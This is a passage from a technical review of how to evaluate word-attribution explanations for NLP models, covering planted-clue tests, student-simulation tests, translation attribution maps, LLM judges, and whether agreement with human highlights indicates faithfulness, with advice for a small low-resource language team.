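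The researchers then tested whether attribution scores could tell the "negative" actor's name from random names in the same reviews. LIME did so better than integrated gradients, which agrees with the BERT results above. Their own method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, with one forward pass instead of 3,000. It selects the attention heads that most favour one label over the other and scores token i as

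sᵢ = Σ_h αᵢ(h) × LDᵢ(h)

where αᵢ(h) is the attention that head h pays to the token, and LDᵢ(h) is how strongly the information taken from that token favours one label. The comparison suits this method, because the team designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names. It also did better than the others at finding a clue that nobody had planted, the rating "4/10".

Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method could mislead when a model processes a sentence properly, because the model may gather information from the whole sentence at the final full stop. A high score on the full stop could therefore mean that the tagger uses the full-stop rule, or only that it stores its result there.

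A trained model may also use a clue in an unexpected way. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small hand-built networks whose whole calculation is known. One computes "A or B", like the toy tagger that needs either "in" or "city". The paper also provides a text test with a planted trigger word. The tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements one of its methods, which a comparison with human highlights would probably have missed.

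Planted clues test only for words that are present, but a missing word can matter too. A Sumerian tagger might label a name as a person because the name lacks {ki}. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared pairs of texts that differed only in an inserted or deleted sentiment signal. The attributions, which were for features inside a language model and not for words, located insertions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance), but deletions hardly at all (0.520). The attribution methods also agreed much more with one another than with the measured effects.

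Finding a planted token is an easy test for an attribution method. A method that fails it is unlikely to be reliable for subtler evidence, but passing does not establish that it is.

### Teaching a student

Another way to judge an explanation is by what someone can learn from it. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained a "student" model to copy the labels that a "teacher" model gave to texts. Some students also received the teacher's top-scored words during training. If f_T(x) is the teacher's label for text x and f_S(x) the student's, the value of the explanations is the increase in

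simulation accuracy = share of new texts for which f_S(x) = f_T(x)

The student never sees explanations of the new texts. Otherwise a useless explanation could get a perfect score by encoding the label, for example by highlighting the first word for negative and the second for positive.

The researchers first tested the idea with human teachers, using film reviews in which annotators had marked the evidence. Some student models learned to attend to the marked words, and others learned to predict the marks as a second task.

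| Training reviews | No explanations | Attention to marked words | Predicting the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

Human highlights helped most when there was little data, but whether they helped depended on how the student model used them. With 600 reviews, having the model predict the highlights didn't help.

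When the teachers were models, attention and integrated gradients helped students most, while saliency and LIME helped least. This nearly reverses the planted-clue results for BERT, where saliency and LIME did best. The two tests measure different things. If a rare word decides one label, a faithful attribution should highlight it, but that highlight helps a student little with texts that don't contain the word.

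### Attribution maps inside a translation model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the idea to translation, with a student that receives the attributions during testing as well as training. They used 220,000 sentence pairs each for translating German, French and Arabic into English. For every pair, they computed eight attribution grids, which they call maps. The teachers were Marian models with about 74 million parameters and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. The student had the same design as Marian but started untrained.

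The researchers scaled each map E to run from 0 to 1 and combined it with the student's raw attention scores A by adding, averaging, replacing or multiplying. Multiplication worked best:

attention = softmax(A ⊙ E) V

Here V holds the value vectors. A score near 0 suppresses a connection, and a score near 1 leaves it almost unchanged.

Without maps, the students scored 25.8 BLEU for German, 27.0 for French and 40.7 for Arabic. The table shows how these scores changed when the researchers multiplied the encoder's attention by maps from Marian. Layer gradient-times-activation applies the input-times-gradient method to the encoder's last layer.

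| Map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 |
| Layer gradient times activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 |
| Saliency | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Input times gradient | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 |
| Grad-SHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 |
| Random scores | −2.8 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
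| Nearly diagonal | −4.2 | −2.9 | −3.3 |

Attribution maps from mBART raised the score by up to 35.9 points, and value zeroing gave the largest gains in every language. Its attention maps were less dependable. For German, they added 12.9 points with multiplication but lowered the score with the other three operations, because mBART's attention concentrates on the last source token.

The results also depended on where the maps were applied. Applying them to only half of the encoder's attention heads changed little. Applying them to the cross-attention, which links the output to the source, usually made translations worse, and the largest gain was 4.7 points.

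These students were learning to reproduce human translations, so their scores are weak evidence of how the teacher works. In a further experiment, they learned to reproduce the Marian teacher's own output, with maps computed for that output. The best BLEU scores rose from 54.6 to 75.4 for German, from 53.4 to 83.0 for French and from 59.5 to 82.8 for Arabic. Attention and value zeroing again ranked highest and Grad-SHAP lowest.

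### How the maps give away the translation

The gains are hard to interpret because the researchers used the finished translation to compute each map, and the student received that map while translating. Suppose the source is *weil der Lehrer seine Stelle verliert* and the translation is "because the teacher loses his job". A good map links the fourth English word to the sixth German one, which gives the student the verb's position in the translation. An ordinary translation model has to predict that position.

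Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the maps leak the translation. They call the setup an oracle, compare the maps to a memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation, and use the BLEU scores only to rank methods. But the leak could affect the ranking too, since some maps may reveal more about the translation than others. The random and diagonal maps can't rule this out, because neither contains information about which words the translation uses. Computing the maps for the teacher's own output doesn't remove the leak, because the maps then reveal that output instead.

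*Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, provides more direct evidence of a leak. Some student models received maps that marked which source and target words were the same part of speech. These maps used the target sentence but no model's attributions. For French to English, they raised BLEU from 28.8 to 43.5, compared with 40.0 for the best attribution map. They also did better for Spanish to Italian, by 40.6 to 38.4. Attribution maps did better for German to English and English to Danish, so they sometimes contain something more useful than matching parts of speech. But a large gain doesn't require any information about how a model translates.

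The 2026 experiments also suggest that the test favours maps that resemble a transformer's own attention. The team trained a small transformer, the Attributor, to predict each map from the source and the translation, and measured how often its top three source tokens matched the map's. Across the eight methods, the correlation between this overlap and the student's BLEU was 0.88 to 0.97. Maps that a transformer can easily reproduce help a transformer most, so a faithful but irregular map could score badly.

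Attention's large lead over integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence that attention is more faithful, especially as integrated gradients did better in an earlier deletion test on translation. A fairer test would withhold the maps when the student translates new sentences, as Pruthi and colleagues did. If the student must have the maps at that stage, the test should count only the gain over a map made from the target sentence alone, such as a word alignment.

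### Predicting a model from its explanation

The student can also be an LLM that just reads the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of English questions, each pair about one passage. A model answered both questions and explained its first answer. GPT-5-mini, as the judge, then predicted the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

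Some explanations were attributions put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-scored sentence. The model wrote the others itself, either as a justification after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge predicted the exact answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
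|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Both | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Both, rewritten by an LLM | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Reasoning helped the judge most, but much of its value probably came from information about the passage, since another model's reasoning worked almost as well. For Qwen, the judge's accuracy rose by 22.3 points with Qwen's own reasoning, 21.8 with Mistral's and 20.1 with Llama's.

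The sentence attributions have a similar problem. The judge's printed instructions include the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge text it would otherwise lack, possibly including the second answer. Random sentences raised accuracy for Llama by only 4.5 points, so choosing the top-scored sentence mattered. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the top-scored sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points.

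Hong and Roth also trained a small student model and withheld the explanations during testing. Attributed sentences and words changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while reasoning still raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. As with the translation maps, attributions looked far more useful when the predictor was given them during the test.

The poor result for single words is discouraging for taggers, because their explanations usually consist of single words. However, one word makes up much more of a five-word phrase than of an encyclopedia passage.

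### What a small team can afford

| Test | Data | Computing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clue | The existing labelled or translated sentences | One extra model | The clue is easier than real evidence |
| Student without explanations during testing | Unlabelled text, which the team's own model labels | Several small students per method | Small gains may be noise |
| Maps inside a translation student | 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair in the published study | 20 GPUs in the published study | The maps reveal the translation |
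| LLM as judge | Hundreds of related inputs | No training | The judge must know the language well |

The team should start with the planted clue, because a script can create the data and nobody has to read the language. For a tagger, the team could copy sentences that contain a name, insert #0 or #1 at random, and relabel the name as a person for #0 and a place for #1. Both tokens should be added to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that it doesn't split them. A tagger trained on the original data should match the new labels only about half the time. If a tagger trained on the data with clues matches nearly all of them, its attributions should point to the inserted token. The team can then choose the attribution method and settings that identify that token most often. It should also report the score for random guesses, as it does with agreement scores.

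A similar test would work for translation. The team could add #0 or #1 at random to the source and a matching invented word to the end of the translation. The model could not guess the final word from its earlier output, so the attribution for that word should fall on the planted token.

A student test suits languages with plenty of unlabelled text. The Sumerian project could have used its tagger to label its many untranslated phrases for a student. For a translation student, it had less than half as many translated phrases as the translation-map study used for each language pair. Training several students from different random starting weights would show whether a gain of a point or two is real.

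An LLM judge is cheap but risky in a low-resource language, where a wrong prediction may only mean that the judge misread the sentence. People who know the language could replace it, but they would need many examples. Pruthi and colleagues note that an earlier study taught its human participants with only 16 or 32 examples, and that most of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant.

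## Studies that measure human agreement and faithfulness together

Tests that use planted clues or student models do not measure whether an attribution looks sensible to a person. A few studies have measured both faithfulness and agreement with people, so we can check whether attributions that match human marks are also more likely to describe the model correctly.

### Why human judgement cannot establish faithfulness

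Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell from an explanation whether it describes the model correctly, and if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. They can judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it seems sensible. Collecting human highlights in advance doesn't solve this, because annotators mark the words they would use to reach an answer themselves.

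Jacovi and Goldberg argue, for similar reasons, that tests of faithfulness should not rely on correct labels. Such tests bring in expectations about what the model should do, but an explanation of a wrong answer should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. Suppose a program highlighted sensible words whenever a tagger was right and odd ones whenever it was wrong. Users would catch more of the tagger's mistakes even if the highlighted words had nothing to do with its decisions.

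The argument seems right, and it also applies to planted clues, because there the researcher knows the correct explanation from having trained the model, not from reading the sentence.

Even so, human references can reveal faults that faithfulness tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism. A highlight on "Posting" would have scored well on a deletion test, because the classifier did use the word. Only someone who knows that the word has nothing to do with religion can see that this is a fault. Basu and Chakraborty likewise warn that a model may faithfully rely on spurious correlations. In a language with only fifty test sentences, an expert who notices an odd highlight may be the only way to find out that the model has learned a bad rule.

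Human references also matter when people have to use the explanation. Someone checking a translation needs highlights on phrases they can recognise and act on. Scores scattered over full stops and word fragments might not help them, even if the scores are faithful.

### Attributions for a sentence and its translation

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Researchers can test this condition without human judgement. Zaman and Belinkov applied it to translations. A multilingual model should treat a sentence and its translation as similar inputs, so a faithful method should give high scores to corresponding words in both. Unlike a deletion test, this doesn't require removing words from sentences.

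They trained mBERT and XLM-R, in English only, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and computed attributions for English sentence pairs and their translations. A word-alignment program linked the words in the two languages. Each English word k then received the total score of the translated words j linked to it:

transferred scoreₖ = Σⱼ scoreⱼ

For example, "8pm" gets the sum of the German scores for "20" and "Uhr". The final step compares the transferred scores with the original English ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The main results average over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

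The researchers separately measured agreement with human highlights, using average precision on an English dataset. The table shows some of the methods, each used to explain the model's top label.

| Method | Consistency across translations | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Embedding length | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.63 |
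| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that different methods are best for faithfulness and for plausibility. Input times gradient ranked first for consistency. Saliency and its variant guided backpropagation, which had identical scores here, ranked first for agreement, but they scored 0.653 against 0.651 for input times gradient, which is effectively a tie.

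Embedding length is the L2 norm of each word's embedding. It would be the same whichever label the model chose, so it is not really an explanation. Across the study's other eleven combinations of method and setting, consistency and agreement correlate at about 0.95, probably because noisy scores, such as means of signed values, do badly on both. LIME, for example, had only 50 altered sentences to learn from, compared with 3,000 in the planted-clue test, where it did well. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of a badly configured attribution method.

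Embedding length came second on consistency even though it cannot explain the model's choice, so high consistency does not establish faithfulness. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so part of its lead over saliency may also come from embedding length. Comprehensiveness did not show that embedding length was unfaithful either, since it scored 0.31 and every method scored between 0.28 and 0.32, but sufficiency ranked it last.

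### Thai, Swahili and Urdu

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the experiment in the three languages on which their models did worst. Average consistency across all methods and settings was 0.14 for Thai, 0.27 for Swahili and 0.25 for Urdu, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the four European languages. Accuracy was also lower, at 58–63% compared with 73–77%, and its correlation with consistency across the seven languages was 0.83.

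This could mean that attributions are less faithful in languages with less data. It could also reflect the models' mistakes or bad word alignments. Embedding length helps separate these explanations because it does not depend on the model's decision. The table averages the results for the two models.

| Method | Four European languages | Thai | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
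| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Embedding length | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Consistency for embedding length is about 70% lower in Thai than in the European languages, and about 25% lower in Swahili and Urdu. For saliency, consistency is 66% lower in Thai, 28% lower in Swahili and 38% lower in Urdu. Most of the gap therefore seems to have little to do with how well the attributions explain decisions. Bad alignments are a likely cause, especially in Thai, which is written without spaces between words. The models' embeddings for these languages may also differ more from the English ones.

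The researchers tested the effect of alignment by replacing the links with random ones. Consistency fell almost to zero, which confirms that the links matter but doesn't show how accurate they are in each language.

Urdu may be a partial exception. With XLM-R, saliency's consistency was 0.25 for Urdu, compared with 0.51 for the European languages. That is a drop of about half, while the drop for embedding length was 31%. The model or its attributions may be worse for Urdu.

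The models' mistakes complicate the comparison further, because Jacovi and Goldberg's condition applies only when the outputs are similar. Since mBERT's accuracy was 30 points lower in Swahili than in English, it must have labelled at least 30% of the Swahili pairs differently from their English originals. For Spanish, the minimum is 6%. Faithful attributions could well differ when the labels do, but the published formula averages over all the pairs.

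A more informative test would keep only the pairs with the same label in both languages. A bilingual speaker could also align fifty of these pairs by hand to see how much of the gap remains.

### Human overlap and faithfulness, text by text

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether human agreement and faithfulness were correlated within each attribution method. For about 400 English sentence pairs per model, they used IoU to measure how much the top-scoring 20% of tokens overlapped with human highlights, and they measured how often those tokens beat random ones in a faithfulness test (the win rate). If agreement were a sign of faithfulness, sentence pairs with more overlap would tend to have higher win rates. All six correlations, for attention and gradient scores from three models, were below 0.04 in absolute value.

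The samples were large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a smaller one remains possible. But even a correlation of 0.14 would explain only 2% of the variation in win rates, too little to help anyone decide which explanations to trust.

Noise may have hidden a stronger relationship. Sentence pairs in this dataset average about 21 words, of which people marked about five. If a model's top 20% is four words, IoU can take only five values. If noise accounted for half the variation in each measure, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.10.

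GPT-2 was also a poor choice for this comparison. When Basu and Chakraborty tried different prompts on the same task, GPT-2 was right 31–34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three labels. There is no reason to expect human highlights to match the evidence behind a guess. However, the correlations were just as low for DeepSeek and Mistral.

These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.95 across methods in the translation study. A team may be able to use agreement with people to reject a noisy method, but not to tell which of a good method's explanations are faithful.

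### Explanations in English for texts in other languages

A team working on a low-resource language may want explanations in English so that more people can read them. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects the evidence an LLM cites. The researchers prompted Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked for a label, one to three pieces of evidence copied from the text, and a short explanation. The evidence was always in the language of the text, while the explanation was either in that language or in English. The models generated this evidence as part of their answers, so it is not a computed attribution.

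The table gives Qwen's results on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement is token F1. Comprehensiveness in this study is the share of texts whose label changes when the software masks the evidence.

| Language of the text | Agreement, explained in the same language | Agreement, explained in English | Comprehensiveness, explained in the same language | Comprehensiveness, explained in English |
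|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.597 | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.507 |
| Hindi | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.719 | 0.461 |
| Arabic | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.659 | 0.484 |
| Bengali | 0.375 | 0.507 | 0.488 | 0.419 |

Across three tasks and both models, comprehensiveness fell in all 24 comparisons and agreement with people rose in 16, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Agreement can therefore improve while the words an attribution highlights become less necessary for the model's predicted label. Agreement rose most in Bengali, and comprehensiveness fell most in Hindi.

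Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards evidence that reads well but doesn't determine the label. But sufficiency, which they define as the share of labels that stay the same when the model sees only the evidence, rose in all 24 comparisons. So the English explanations may have cited real evidence while other words in the text supported the same label, as with the toy tagger's two clues. The researchers also didn't compare the evidence with random words, so it is hard to know how much of each score is due to masking itself.

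The human evidence is also weak. All the non-English texts are machine translations. Bilingual annotators checked 50 per language and found that 86–92% fully kept their meaning. For the sentence pairs, the researchers didn't use human highlights. They machine-translated people's written explanations and counted any matching words in the text as marked, so the agreement score partly measures shared wording. In one Hindi example, *isliye* ("therefore") counts as human evidence because it appears in both the text and the explanation. In an Arabic example, "the rain" in the explanation doesn't match "it was raining" in the text.

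Bilingual annotators rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the agreement scores. This supports using agreement scores to estimate plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation.

### Deleting the words that people marked

Researchers can also run a deletion test on the human highlights. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this for six English datasets and four types of model. The test uses no attribution method, so the toolkit cannot be the cause of a bad result.

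The highlights often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. The table shows four examples. Sufficiency here is 1 if the model makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone, and 0 otherwise.

| Text | Marked by people | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about an album, with a claim about its release year | Evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The highlight is incomplete |
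| A comment with two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other attack is enough |
| "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch" | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model has not learned that these words alone conflict |
| A polite comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model assumes "no attack" by default |

Only the first two examples are clearly due to the annotators. The couch example could reveal a weakness in the model, and normalising for the model's output on an empty text corrects the polite-comment example. The scores for human highlights also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so two saved versions of the same tagger could give different results for the same expert's marks.

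Carton and colleagues conclude that human highlights fail either because they leave out relevant evidence or because the model uses that evidence badly. The Sumerian team could have run this test on the place name *ur-bi2-lum{ki}* by masking "ur" and "ki", the signs its expert had marked.

### Human, self-generated and computed highlights

Brandl and Eberle compared highlights from human annotators, the LLMs themselves and two attribution methods. The methods were input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. The texts were film-review sentences and news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. The researchers masked the highlighted words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative.

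Masking the words the models had listed lowered the probability at least as quickly as masking the words humans had highlighted. Computed attributions were generally worse at finding the first few important words, although layer-wise relevance propagation did better than input times gradient.

The test gave the human and self-generated highlights an advantage. Neither came with a ranking, so the researchers searched for the masking order that would have the greatest effect. They apparently masked the words from computed attributions in order of score. When they masked the self-generated words in random order, the steep early drop disappeared. A fairer comparison would run the same search on the top-scored words from each attribution method. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) also cites a conflicting study by Fayyaz and others that found computed attributions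 more faithful than self-explanations and closer to human highlights.

In the news articles, common function words made up 34–39% of the most influential words marked by humans and 35–38% of the self-generated ones, but only 12–25% of the computed ones. The attribution methods gave more weight to names, dates, news agencies such as Reuters, and the start-of-text marker.

Nobody would highlight that opening marker as evidence of forced labour, but the model may need it to process the text, so this kind of disagreement is harmless. If a classifier trained on such articles gave "Reuters" a high score, that would deserve more attention, because one agency may cover forced labour more often than others.

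### Training models on human highlights

RoBERTa was sometimes more accurate with only the human highlights than with the full text. Carton and colleagues found this in four of their six datasets, in some cases only after training the model on the highlights alone. Human highlights can therefore contain good evidence that an ordinary model doesn't fully use. One way to encourage a model to use it is to add a second term to the training loss:

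L = L_label + λ × L_highlight

L_label penalises wrong labels, L_highlight penalises differences between an attribution and the human marks, and λ sets the balance between them.

Because such training directly rewards agreement, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) also checked attribution methods that the training had not used. If the model had learned to rely on the marked words, these methods should also have given those words higher scores.

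The table shows agreement on film-review sentences as AUC, where 0.5 is chance. ALTI tracks how information from different words mixes across all the model's layers. The last column gives F1 on full-length film reviews from another collection.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.910 |
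| Highlights through top-layer attention | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.931 |
| Strict limit, attention rollout | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.896 |
| Strict limit, input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.758 |

Training through top-layer attention more than doubled that method's agreement with human annotations but barely changed agreement for the other attribution methods. Attention in the last layer had moved to the marked words, while the lower layers processed the sentence much as before. F1 on the other reviews rose slightly, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly, and probably not because the model relied more on the marked words.

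Ferreira and colleagues then set a strict limit on the highlight loss. Agreement rose for almost every attribution method that covers the whole network, so the model probably did rely more on the marked words. But the model also became less accurate, especially on reviews from other collections.

Kamp and colleagues tested a similar kind of training on four small language models and 14 English task set-ups. It improved each model's average score in six to eight of the 14 set-ups. BERT gained most, with a 14% improvement in recognising arguments about new topics. The researchers could not predict from the sufficiency of the highlights which tasks would benefit. On hate speech, words that at least one annotator had marked usually helped more than words that all of them had marked.

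Training on highlights is therefore risky for a language with one or two experts. It also means that those experts' highlights can no longer serve as an independent check on the model.

### Four combinations of agreement and faithfulness

A team that measures both properties can sort its explanations into four groups, by whether agreement is high or low and whether faithfulness is high or low. An explanation should count as high in agreement if it overlaps with the expert's marks more than random words would. It should count as high in faithfulness if deleting its words changes the model's output more than deleting random words does, and the same holds for replacing them. Some explanations will be high on both by chance. If 60 out of 100 have high agreement and 50 have high faithfulness, about 30 would have both even if the two properties were unrelated.

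Banerjee and colleagues sorted Qwen's explanations in a similar way, by how each measure changed with the switch to English. For the sentence pairs, they report that agreement rose and comprehensiveness fell in 41% of examples, and that both fell in another 22%. These shares don't fit their main results, in which average comprehensiveness dropped by 14 percentage points. If comprehensiveness fell in 63% of examples, the average would have dropped by at least 26 points, even if it rose in all the others.

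If agreement and faithfulness are both high, the model relied on words that the expert accepts as evidence, at least for that sentence. This doesn't show that the model has learned the right rule. A tagger that uses "in" to label Florence as a place might give it the same label in "She believed in Florence", where Florence is a person.

If agreement is high but faithfulness is low, the team should first check whether other words in the text were enough to support the same label. If not, the problem is with the explanation, and the team shouldn't present the highlighted words as the model's reasons. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. Qwen correctly decided that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained this in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that phrase didn't change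 the label. When it explained in Hindi, it also cited taking the umbrella, and masking both phrases did change the label. The next step would be to mask only the umbrella phrase. If the label changed, the rain alone was not enough. If it stayed the same, either phrase was enough and the English explanation had cited real evidence.

Explanations with low agreement and high faithfulness are the most useful for finding faults in the model. The full-stop rule would produce this combination, but so would a good clue that the expert overlooked or a human reference that includes too much. In an Arabic example from the same study, Qwen cited "Its capital is Cairo" to support a claim about the capital of Egypt, and masking those words changed the label. Agreement was only 0.33 because the human reference also included the statement that Egypt is a country in North Africa. The team should ask the expert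 whether the unexpected words are reasonable evidence. If they are not, the team can write new sentences in which the clue points to the wrong label, such as "Sidney Bell sold the barley for Florence."

If human agreement and faithfulness are both low, the team can't yet conclude anything about the model. The attribution method may have failed, or the sentence may be too short for the deletion test to work. The team can switch to attribution settings that found a planted clue, and it can directly mask the words the expert marked. If masking those words changes the label more than masking random words does, the model was using the expected evidence and the attribution missed it. If not, the model may be relying on something that neither the toolkit nor the expert has identified.
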